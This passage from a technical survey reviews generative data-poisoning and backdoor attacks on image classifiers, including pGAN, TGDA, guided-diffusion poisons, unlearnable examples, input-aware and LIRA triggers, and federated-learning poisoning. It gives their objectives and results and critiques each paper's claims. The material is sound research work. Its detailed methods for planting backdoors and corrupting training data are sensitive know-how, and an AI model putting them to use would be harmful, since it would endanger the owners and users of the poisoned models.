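where $m$ is the number of examples in the batch. The second part raises the classifier's loss on the generator's own output. During this step the classifier's weights are constants, and the formula contains neither a genuine validation set nor an estimate of how the classifier would respond to training on the poison.

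On its own, this step is evasion, and it becomes poisoning only because the classifier then trains on the generator's output. If the attacker froze the classifier instead, the generator would learn to produce images that the discriminator accepts as 5s but the classifier labels as something else, much like the unrestricted adversarial examples of Song and colleagues. The generator never optimises the damage to the classifier's performance on genuine data, which the experimenters measure afterwards.

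A related attack was much weaker when the classifier was not retrained. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained a poisoning generator with and without updating the classifier between generator updates. With 20 classifier updates per round, the poison reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy by 1.50 percentage points. With none, it reduced accuracy by 0.02 points, even though the generator's gradient included an estimate of the classifier's response.

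The printed algorithm differs from the formulas in two places. For generated examples, the discriminator's update uses $\log D$ instead of the $\log(1 - D)$ in $V$. This would train the discriminator to accept the poison, so it is presumably a misprint. The generator's update also omits the factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the loss on poison in $W$.

The missing factor affects how to interpret one of the experiments. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that a small $\lambda$ during training led to weaker attacks. They attribute this to a smaller gradient from the classifier, which leaves the generator focused on fooling the discriminator. That explanation follows from the formula for $W$, but not from the algorithm, where $\lambda$ influences the generator only through what the classifier has learned. If the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, the attacks must have been weaker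 for another reason. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on little poison stays close to an unpoisoned one, so the generator may never have to produce poison that still works after the classifier adapts.

They recommend a large $\lambda$ even for an attacker who expects to control little of the real training set. They usually set it to 0.9 times the poisoned class's share of the data. With two classes of similar size, poison makes up more than 40% of the classifier's training data while pGAN trains.

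### Results on small image sets

The main tests used two pairs of easily confused classes. The MNIST pair was 3s and 5s, with the poison labelled 5. The pair from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, was sneakers and ankle boots, with the poison labelled ankle boot. The experimenters tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, trained five generators for each, and tested each generator in ten runs on newly trained classifiers. Each classifier had 500 training images per class, which an outlier filter screened beforehand.

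The attack did the most damage at the lowest value, $\alpha = 0.1$. When poison made up 40% of the training set, error on 3s and 5s rose from 2.5% to over 12%. The poison replaced genuine 5s to keep the two classes the same size, so at that rate only 100 of the 500 images labelled 5 were genuine. The attack did less damage on Fashion-MNIST, even though the unpoisoned classifier made more errors there (4.75%), so a high error rate without an attack is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can poison a classifier.

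The generated 5s mixed features of both digits. Some were close to 3s and differed from genuine 5s only in the upper stroke. The generated ankle boots looked like high-topped sneakers or low-topped boots, and some of the genuine images were just as hard to classify.

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or above, the outlier filter rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator avoids unusual examples, which every genuine dataset contains. But the filter also rejected little of the poison at $\alpha = 0$, when the discriminator played no part. They attribute this to the similarity of the two digits, since even an obvious 3 is not far from the genuine 5s. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator hides the poison. The damage tests did not include $\alpha = 0$, so they don't show how much harm the attacker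 gives up for realism.

Label flipping, which puts wrong labels on genuine images, is a much simpler attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when the victim has no defence, but also to be easier to detect. They therefore compared pGAN with a version meant to be harder to detect, which flips labels only on images close to the other class's average. pGAN did more damage than this version. It also made the classifier label more 3s as 5s without making it label more 5s as 3s, while label flipping increased both kinds of error.

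That specificity matters most when there are more than two classes. In another test, the experimenters trained pGAN against a classifier for 3s and 5s only, then used the poison against a classifier for all ten digits with 10,000 training images. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error rate rose only slightly, so an owner who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the change.

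The attack was harder than the 4% figure suggests, because that share amounts to 400 images, all labelled 5, in a training set that would normally contain around 900 images of that digit. To have the same effect on one class in a dataset with a thousand classes, an attacker would need a much smaller share of the whole set, but might still need a large share of that class.

The attack also had less effect on larger training sets. With the poisoning rate fixed at 20%, the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images, even though the number of poisoned images also grew tenfold. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that more data makes learning more stable, which limits general damage but still allows backdoors and attacks on particular inputs.

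### pGAN on the full MNIST training data

Lu and colleagues tested pGAN independently, against classifiers for all ten MNIST digits and without reducing the dataset to a small sample. They compared it with their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which trains an autoencoder to turn genuine images into poison without changing their labels. The autoencoder is trained to maximise the classifier's loss on separate genuine data, as the bilevel problem requires. TGDA calculates how the poison affects the trained weights using the formula with the inverse matrix of second derivatives, but a numerical shortcut avoids computing the matrix.

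The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the poison equals 3% of the training set. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| TGDA with a shared loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |

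pGAN did much more damage to the neural networks than the back-gradient attack of 2017, which had looked effective on 1,000 training images. For the convolutional network, a loss of 0.74 points nearly doubles the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.61%. But no attack reduced accuracy by as many points as the percentage of poison it added. Lu and colleagues count this as a limitation of their own method, since they would like a small amount of poison to cause a much larger loss of accuracy.

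The last row shows a test of the assumption behind pGAN, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the classifier minimises, measured on the poisoned training set. This attack has almost no effect. Lu and colleagues had warned that this loss need not reflect the poison's influence on test data. pGAN's generator and classifier also share a loss, so it is surprising that pGAN works so well. The comparison may be less reliable than it looks, because the two neural-network figures in that row are identical to those the paper reports for an older attack called Min-max.

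A possible explanation is that realism helps the poisoner here. A neural network can memorise an odd-looking example without changing its answers on ordinary ones, but it has more difficulty fitting a wrong example surrounded by genuine data without affecting its answers on those neighbours. Another of Lu and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. They normally train the autoencoder to reproduce genuine images before the attack. When they skipped this step, the poison looked unlike the training data, and the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 points to 0.41. However, skipping it also gives the autoencoder a worse starting point, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. In pGAN's two-feature test with logistic regression, by contrast, realism removed most of the harm.

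pGAN's poison passed a loss filter that removed the 3% of training examples with the highest loss. The filter reduced the damage by no more than 0.03 points on any of the three models. The 2017 autoencoder's poison, which stood out by its loss, would probably have fared much worse.

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data, loss function and architecture, which they concede is unrealistic in most practical cases. They suggest using a surrogate when the attacker knows less. The choice of surrogate had a large effect on TGDA. Poison made against the convolutional network reduced accuracy by 3.22 points on logistic regression and 1.47 on the three-layer network, about as much as poison made against those models did. Poison made against logistic regression reduced the accuracy of the two neural networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points.

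TGDA also works on CIFAR-10, where 3% poison reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The attack took 162 hours with the work divided among eight processors. Lu and colleagues thought poisoning deeper models or larger datasets such as ImageNet would still require a lot of computation.

### Poison with plausible labels

pGAN's attacker chooses the label of each poisoned example, which is impossible if the victim collects images and has its own staff label them. A clean-label attack avoids the problem by using examples whose labels look correct to a person. TGDA is meant to be one, and Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, designed another around a GAN.

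Zhao and Lao start from the observation that every classifier gets some genuine images wrong. They treat these images as naturally occurring poison and train a GAN in two phases to produce more like them. The loss pulls each generated example towards one kind of reference example and away from another. They report that the generated images look plausible to people, reduce overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and get past a defence that detects outliers in the data. For the ImageNet experiments, they used an existing BigGAN, a large image generator, because training one from scratch takes a long time.

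Zhao and Lao present this as the first clean-label attack on overall accuracy. Feng and colleagues had already reduced overall accuracy in 2019 without changing any labels, although they altered every training image. An image that a classifier gets wrong is also not necessarily natural poison, because training on it with a correct label may teach the classifier something it had missed.

### Guided diffusion

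More recent work has largely replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and aims at narrower damage. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to make the victim model misclassify one chosen test image while remaining accurate on the rest. The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its weights, has access to the training set, and cannot assign wrong labels.

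Existing attacks of this kind take random genuine images and change them slightly. The best of them, Witches' Brew, uses gradient matching. For a target image $x'$ and the wrong class $y'$ that the attacker wants, it looks for a poisoned image $x_p$ with a plausible label $y_p$ that minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x_p, y_p),\; \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x', y')\big),$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of a surrogate and the cosine measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If it equals 1, training on the correctly labelled poison moves the weights in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label. Gradient matching therefore controls the direction in which the weights move, which pGAN does not.

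Souri and colleagues noticed that some images make much better starting points than others, so they generated their own. At each step $t$, a diffusion model estimates the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ remaining in the current image $x_t$ and removes part of it. Guidance adjusts that estimate:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell.$$

The guidance loss $\ell$ falls as the image becomes more useful, and $s(t)$ sets how strongly $\ell$ steers the process. One part of $\ell$ keeps the image in its labelled class, as judged by a classifier. The other part is the gradient-matching loss, which Souri and colleagues weight very lightly so that the image still looks natural. The generated images often share the target's colours but show an object of the labelled class.

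An existing attack then alters the generated images within a perturbation budget, as it would alter genuine ones, and the attacker keeps only the images with the lowest poisoning loss. The table compares the results with those of Witches' Brew on ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16 levels out of 255.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Witches' Brew | Guided diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
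| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 20% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.004% | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 20% | 80% |

The percentages measure how often the victim model misclassified the chosen image as the attacker wanted. All are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials per setting, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between 20% and 80% is still large. In a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, 50 of the same images raised the success rate from 29.1% to 47.7%.

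These poisoning rates are far below pGAN's, but changing the answer on one image requires a much smaller change to the model than raising its error on a whole class. The result confirms that a large training set offers little protection against targeted poisoning, as Muñoz-González and colleagues had suggested.

The attack is weaker when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded 37.5% of the time with 50 images against the closely related ResNet-34, and 13.75% of the time with 100 images against MobileNet-V2, a network built for phones. Witches' Brew succeeded 20% and 0% of the time in the same tests.

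People classified the generated CIFAR-10 images correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for genuine ones. The guidance towards the labelled class may have made the generated images more typical than real photographs. People saw the images before the final alteration, so the study does not show whether they would notice that change. One of the seven defences that Souri and colleagues tested, which removes examples with unusual internal features, cut backdoor success from 47.7% to 16.2%, so their claim that the poison bypasses all seven is overstated.

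In 2017, researchers used a generator for its speed. Guided diffusion is slower, but the attacker needs very few poisoned images. The attacker has to train a diffusion model on all or much of the victim's dataset, run a compute-intensive guided search for each image, and discard many of the results. Souri and colleagues list all three as limitations and ask whether a general text-to-image model could be used instead.

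*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing clean-label backdoor methods are much less successful on generated images than on natural ones, so using generated images does not in itself make poisoning more effective. The images of Souri and colleagues were different because the attacker had guided their generation towards the poisoning objective and then kept the best. *PCDM* (2026) proposes a diffusion model that generates poisoned training data for a given label, for use by attackers who participate in a shared training process.

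### When the victim generates the poison

Developers increasingly train classifiers on synthetic images, which gives attackers another way to poison the training data. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a diffusion model on images that include a trigger. When a developer uses the model normally to generate examples of every class, the images for the attacker's chosen class carry the trigger, and a classifier trained on them learns the backdoor.

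Some earlier backdoors in diffusion models worked only if the attacker could add a trigger to the noise from which the model generates an image. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) removes that requirement, so the attacker does not need access to the model once the developer has it. The method can target particular classes and support several backdoors at once. The paper also studies the effect on classifiers trained on the synthetic images.

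In this kind of attack, the poisoning rate depends on how many synthetic images the developer uses. The attacker has to persuade the developer to use the compromised model, but does not have to insert anything into the developer's own dataset.

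## Poisoning by altering existing training data, and backdoor triggers

An attacker who can edit a dataset can poison it without adding new examples. A generator can slightly alter each genuine image without changing its label, so that every image still matches its label.

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng and colleagues trained a generator of this kind by letting it follow the training of an imaginary victim. The generator is built like an autoencoder. It takes an image $x$ and outputs noise $g_w(x)$ of the same dimensions, where $w$ stands for its weights. Its objective is

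$$\max_{w} \sum_{(x,y)} J\big(\theta^*(w), x, y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} J\big(\theta, x + g_w(x), y\big).$$

This is the same bilevel poisoning problem, except that the classifier trains only on altered images, and the same images without the noise represent the clean ones it will classify later. The pseudo-updates described earlier make the problem tractable by using the classifier after one more training step in place of the fully trained one.

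This network has no discriminator. Its last layer computes $\epsilon \cdot \tanh(\cdot)$, which lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. This bound replaces the realism term, but nothing rewards the generator for making the noise smaller or more natural than the bound requires.

The table gives the accuracy on clean test images. The ImageNet subset had only two classes, a songbird (the bulbul) and jellyfish.

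| Dataset | Bound $\epsilon$ | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% |

On the ImageNet subset, the poisoned classifier did about as well as guessing. It scored four points higher, but that difference means little because the test set had only 100 images and the result varied by 11 points between runs. The noise seems to have been easier to learn than the photographs, since the classifier got 93% of labels right from the noise alone.

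The MNIST classifier was almost always wrong on clean digits, so it must have learned something about the digits themselves and attached it to the wrong labels. If it had learned only the noise, it should have done about as well as guessing, because clean digits don't contain that noise.

An attacker can also choose which wrong labels the model assigns. Feng and colleagues replaced the correct label $y$ in the outer part with a label of the attacker's choice, and minimised the loss instead of maximising it. When they aimed to have each MNIST digit classified as the next one up, the model gave 79.7% of test images the intended wrong label.

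The noise also harmed classifiers that the generator had not trained against. On MNIST, these included two that are not neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. However, MNIST accuracy fell suddenly only once the noise bound $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.15, which is half the value in the table but still a large change to a pixel.

### Data that owners make unlearnable

Later work developed this attack into a way to protect data, as Feng and colleagues had already suggested. People who post photographs online can alter them first, so that a company that collects them without permission cannot train a good model on them. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the same nested objective, but treats the owner who alters the data as the defender and the unauthorised trainer as the attacker. The attacker has the altered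 images but neither the originals nor the noise.

The generator of Feng and colleagues took too long to train for most owners. *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (2022) reports that training it for CIFAR-10 took 10 days on one graphics card, while the paper's own method, ShortcutGen, took 2 to 2.5 hours on the same hardware. ShortcutGen trains its generator against networks with random weights, so it does not have to follow a classifier through training. The paper calls these networks discriminators, but they do not judge whether an image looks genuine.

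An owner may not need a generator. The same paper tested error-minimising noise, which makes the training images so easy to classify that the model learns little from their real content. A classifier trained on images with this noise never exceeded 24.3% accuracy, compared with 94.17% for one trained on clean images. Adversarial perturbations computed separately for each image can serve the same purpose. A generator's advantage is that it could protect each new photograph in a single pass, if its noise also works on images outside its training set.

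Several newer generators are designed to reduce computation or widen the protection. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes one that approximates the solution to a game in which the owner moves first and the trainer responds. Another, the Versatile Transferable Generator, simulates changes in the data during training so that its noise works on more model architectures. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) also lists a generator for image segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) and one that works from text descriptions.

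Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that existing unlearnable examples fail badly after low-pass filtering, which removes an image's fine detail and leaves the broad shapes. The noise that protected the images was mostly in the fine detail. A trainer could therefore defeat much of this protection with a standard filter, without knowing how the owner made the noise.

Cai and colleagues respond by training their own generator with random bands of detail removed, so that the remaining bands must provide the protection. They also make the coarse and fine parts of the noise consistent with each other. This should help against filters, but it prepares the generator only for a countermeasure that is already known. Once the owner publishes an image, they cannot recall the copies, and the trainer can keep trying new ways to clean them.

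Protection also depends on how the model is trained. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) reports that most existing methods cannot protect data against both supervised training and contrastive training, which learns by comparing images and often uses no labels. This is probably because much of the noise works by encoding the label, so a model trained without labels is less likely to rely on the noise.

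Some owners want to keep their data useful to people they approve. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) proposes sending authorised users the noise over a secure channel. To send less data, the owner averages the noise within each class and sends one pattern per class. This is probably less secure, because one leaked pattern would expose every image in its class.

### DeepPoison and its two discriminators

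Unlearnable examples harm the whole model, whereas *DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) alters training images to make the model confuse one class with another. On MNIST, its generator adds features of the digit 9 to images of 4s while keeping them recognisable as 4s. A model trained on these images learns to associate those features with the label 4, so it can classify an unaltered 9 as a 4 at test time.

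The paper's abstract describes two discriminators. One limits how much the image changes, and the other acts as the target model to test whether the poison works. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ comes from a network that compares altered images with originals, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}$ penalises pixel differences between the two. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FE}}$ measures how far the altered images' features are from those the attacker wants to plant.

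Only the network behind $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is a discriminator in the usual sense. The other "discriminator" is a feature extractor that the attacker trains beforehand on the complete dataset and then keeps fixed, so it is closer to a surrogate model. The overall loss closely resembles AdvGAN's. As with pGAN, the generator's own update does not calculate how training on the poison would change the victim model.

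On two collections of face photographs, the attack succeeded up to 91.74% of the time when poison made up 7% of the training data. Chen and colleagues also tested two defences that look for unusual training images, but according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, neither lowered the success rate by more than about 10%. The attack worked better between classes that already looked alike, which fits pGAN's results on 3s and 5s.

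The paper's statistical test does not support its claim that DeepPoison beats other hard-to-detect attacks. Chen and colleagues start from the hypothesis that DeepPoison is worse than each rival, and treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the hypothesis is false. But a high p-value means the data give little reason to reject the hypothesis. Without a defence, the only p-value below 0.05 was for the hidden trigger attack, which the paper describes as the exception to DeepPoison's lead.

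Chen and colleagues call this the first poisoning attack that unaltered images can trigger, although they also say that several of the older attacks they tested need no change to the test image. An attacker who cannot edit the model's input can still use such an attack. But it may also be easier to notice, since an owner who checks accuracy class by class would see the errors on ordinary 9s. A face recogniser is harder to check this way, because the owner may not test it on the person who triggers the error.

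### Generators of backdoor triggers

BadNets used the same trigger on every image, so a defender could search for one small pattern that changes the model's answer on all of them. A generator can vary the trigger from image to image.

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, train a trigger generator together with the victim model. The generator turns noise $z$ into a small trigger $t = g_w(z)$, which the attacker pastes onto the image at one of several locations. If $x \oplus t$ stands for the marked image and $c$ for the class that the attacker wants, the two networks solve

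$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, x, y) + J(\theta, x \oplus t, c)\big], \qquad \min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, x \oplus t, c)\big].$$

The victim learns to classify ordinary images correctly and marked ones as $c$, while the generator learns to make triggers that the victim can easily recognise. Salem and colleagues modelled the design on a GAN, with the victim in the discriminator's place. Unlike the opposing networks in a GAN, the generator and victim are both trained to lower the loss on marked images. A conditional version also gives the generator the target class, so that one network can make triggers for every class.

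The backdoors worked almost every time on all three datasets, with little effect on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model poisoned using the conditional version was 92% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for an unpoisoned model. However, triggers made of random pixels also succeeded 100% of the time, so the backdoor did not depend on the generator. The generator's triggers for MNIST looked nearly identical until the experimenters added more randomness to the network.

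A generator is useful here because the attacker can add further terms to the loss. One detection method trains classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and 98% of these classifiers detected the model backdoored by the conditional version. Salem and colleagues then added a similar classifier to the training as a discriminator, to assess whether the model, rather than an image, looked clean. After that, only 2% of the detection classifiers recognised the backdoored model, while the attack success rate and clean accuracy each fell by less than 1%.

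These triggers vary with the noise and the target class but do not depend on the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, make a separate trigger $g(x)$ for each image and train the victim so that it does not work on others. For each training image $x$, they pick another image $x'$ at random and use one of three losses:

$$\begin{cases} J(\theta,\, x \oplus g(x),\, c) & \text{with probability } 0.1,\\ J(\theta,\, x \oplus g(x'),\, y) & \text{with probability } 0.1,\\ J(\theta,\, x,\, y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

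The top line teaches the backdoor. The middle line puts another image's trigger on $x$ and keeps the correct label, so the model learns to ignore a trigger that doesn't match its image. Both networks train on this loss plus a diversity term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|},$$

which becomes very large if two different images receive nearly the same trigger. Without it, the generator would settle on one trigger for everything. The loss has no realism term, but a predefined mask controls where the trigger replaces the image.

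| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The last column shows that the triggers were mostly, but not completely, specific to their images. On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger raised the error rate from 5.4% to 11.8%.

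Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, make the trigger nearly invisible by spreading it over the whole image. Their marked image is $T_w(x) = x + g_w(x)$, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + \beta J\big(\theta, T_{w^*(\theta)}(x), c\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\theta) = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y)} J\big(\theta, T_w(x), c\big).$$

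The outer problem is now the choice of classifier, which reverses the nesting in *Learning to Confuse*. The training procedure still closely follows the memory-saving version of that paper's pseudo-updates. Afterwards, it holds the generator fixed and trains only the classifier, which otherwise did not reach normal accuracy on the harder datasets.

Doan and colleagues compare this to the adversarial game in a GAN, but in their formula both networks again lower the loss on marked images. The conflict is inside the classifier, where learning the backdoor can interfere with learning the ordinary task. They also describe LIRA as the first method to learn the trigger and the poisoned classifier together, although both 2020 methods already did so.

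With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on four datasets, and clean accuracy was about the same as for an unpoisoned model. Doan and colleagues also explained several attacks to people and asked them to pick out the genuine images from a mixture of genuine and marked traffic signs. The participants were wrong 50.4% of the time for LIRA, about the same as guessing, and 7.4% for a visible patch.

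In a harder version of the attack, the model must classify each marked image as the class after its true one. LIRA's success rate in this version was 94% on CIFAR-10 but only 59% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where the model's accuracy on unmarked images was 58%. To output the next class, a model must in effect first identify the true one, so its ordinary accuracy limits the attack.

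Doan and colleagues found little difference between bounds from 0.001 to 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the file would erase it. At that setting, the attack would work only for someone who can give the model unrounded numbers.

### Control of training, and the share of marked data

All three methods, in their main form, assume that the attacker trains the victim model and then gives it to a customer, such as a company that downloads a ready-made model or pays someone else to train one. This is a much stronger assumption than that the attacker controls some of the training data. The customer never sees the training data, so they can't inspect it for poison.

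The poisoning rate also has a different meaning in these attacks. Nguyen and Tran mark an image with probability 0.1, but they draw again each time the image comes up, so nearly every image carries a trigger at some point in a long training run. LIRA uses every image in both clean and marked form and weights the two losses equally. Neither the 0.1 probability nor the equal weighting measures how much of a fixed dataset an outsider would need to corrupt.

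| Method | What the trigger depends on | Clean accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Attack success rate (CIFAR-10) | Share of marked training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salem and colleagues, conditional version | Noise and target class | 92% | About 100% | 30% (measured on MNIST) |
| Nguyen and Tran | The image | 94.65% | 99.32% | 10% at each step |
| LIRA | The image | 94% | 100% | Every image, clean and marked |

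Salem and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only poison the data. They trained their generators with CIFAR-10 victims, then added the resulting triggers to MNIST images with the target label. An MNIST classifier trained normally on the poisoned dataset learned the backdoor perfectly, and a poisoning rate of about 10% was enough. Training the generator and victim together had required 30%, probably because the triggers kept changing while the victim was learning them.

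The test is good evidence that a visible trigger can work without the attacker controlling training. It is weaker evidence about triggers like LIRA's, which are very faint and come from a generator trained closely with one classifier. However, image-specific triggers can work through the data alone. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (2021), the attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of the training images.

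### One generator for training and for use

Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion more closely than any other attack because they use the same generator for both. The generator adds a trigger to training images and, after deployment, to the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. AdvGAN uses its generator only to attack models that are already trained, while *Learning to Confuse* uses its generator only to poison training data.

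The connection is also visible in the objective. Leaving out the weights and the nesting, all three trigger generators work with

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, x, y) + J(\theta, T_w(x), c)\big].$$

If the attacker holds the victim's parameters $\theta$ fixed, only the term containing $w$ matters, which is the attack term for targeted evasion. If the attacker holds the generator fixed instead, the attack is ordinary backdoor training with a ready-made trigger, as in BadNets. The trigger-generator methods adjust both the generator and $\theta$, so the attacker can adapt the input and the model to each other.

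That second freedom makes the attacker's task much easier, because a backdoor generator helps create a weakness in the model instead of having to find an existing one, as an evasion generator does. On CIFAR-10, LIRA succeeded every time with a change of just over one brightness level per pixel, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, while AdvGAN sometimes failed even with a limit of eight levels.

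A backdoor can be difficult to identify from the marked image because, as Nguyen and Tran note, triggers that vary with the input are hard to distinguish from the adversarial noise that affects all deep networks. A defender with a comparable clean model could try the same image on it. If the clean model makes the same error, the image may be an adversarial example.

### VagueGAN and image-generation pipelines

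*VagueGAN* (Faisal and Jhuma, 2025) applies the idea to a victim model that produces images instead of labels. It adds a third network, PoisonerNet, to an image-generating GAN. PoisonerNet makes a small change $\delta$ to the training image $x$, giving $x' = x + \delta$, and the GAN trains on a mixture of changed and unchanged inputs. In the paper's example, 30% of training steps use the changed image. The attacker wants the GAN to learn a hidden response to the change while still producing normal-looking images. The method is unrelated to a 2023 attack on federated learning that is also called VagueGAN.

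No pixel may change by more than 0.08. The paper calls this an 8% change in intensity, but its pixels run from −1 to 1, so it is 4% of the range, or about 10 brightness levels. PoisonerNet minimises

$$\log D(x') + \lambda_1 \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta) - \lambda_3\,\mathrm{Lap}(\delta).$$

The squared distance keeps the change small, $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term rewards fine structure. The attack term is $\log D(x')$, which falls when the discriminator classifies the changed image as fake.

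This loss does not describe a backdoor very well. It does not specify what the attacker wants the image generator to produce, and the image generator's own loss only rewards realistic output. The attack term also works against the stated aim of getting changed images past the discriminator.

The experiments are equally limited. Faisal and Jhuma started from a single image, added synthetic variations of it, and measured success with a metric they devised themselves. They then passed the GAN's output to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using ControlNet, which makes the new picture follow an outline of the old one. They report that the poisoning survives this step and that poisoned outputs can look better than clean ones. But they extracted the outlines with one edge detector before poisoning and a different one during it, so the change of detector may account for some of the difference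 between the final pictures.

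## Poisoning in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or factories, train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each participant trains it further on private data and sends back the new weights, and the server averages them. If $B$ participants return the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_B$, the next shared model is

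$$\theta = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\theta_i.$$

Federated learning suits an attacker with a generator. A malicious participant receives a fresh copy of the shared model every round and can compute gradients through it, using it as a discriminator or as the victim model. pGAN's attacker had to train a classifier for that purpose. The server also sees only model parameters, so defences that inspect training data fail, as *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) notes.

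Nobody will look at the poisoned images, so the purpose of making them realistic is to make the resulting update resemble an honest one. Averaging also dilutes each update. With ten participants, each moves the shared model by only a tenth of its own change. An attacker who controls what the device sends can multiply the change to compensate, but larger updates are easier to notice.

### PoisonGAN

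An attacker who wants the shared model to confuse two classes needs examples of them and may not have any. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced PoisonGAN in 2020 to generate such examples. The attacker behaves honestly at first and uses the shared model as the discriminator for a generator that starts from random noise. Because the shared model has learned from everyone's data, its gradients carry information about classes that the attacker doesn't hold, and the generator learns to produce typical examples of them. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes an attack of this kind in which the attacker then makes poisoned examples from the generated ones, trains on them and sends back a scaled-up update.

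The generator only learns to imitate data, and the attacker then poisons the shared model by giving the generated samples wrong labels. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the shared model reached over 80% accuracy on both its ordinary task and the attacker's.

PoisonGAN had much less effect in a test by Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*. Malicious participants used it to enlarge their datasets by 10%, then relabelled one class as another. With 30% of participants malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for relabelling alone. But the images were spread evenly across participants, so the attackers already had genuine examples to relabel. The test did not cover attackers without such examples, for whom imitation should matter most.

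### The 2023 VagueGAN

Sun and colleagues published an attack called VagueGAN in 2023. The attack uses a conditional GAN, which a malicious participant trains on its own images before federated training begins. The generator takes noise and a label and learns to make very noisy images that roughly resemble the participant's data. The attacker then replaces every genuine image with a generated one that has the same label, trains normally on these images and sends back the weights.

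The loss is a modified GAN objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big((1+\kappa)D(x)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

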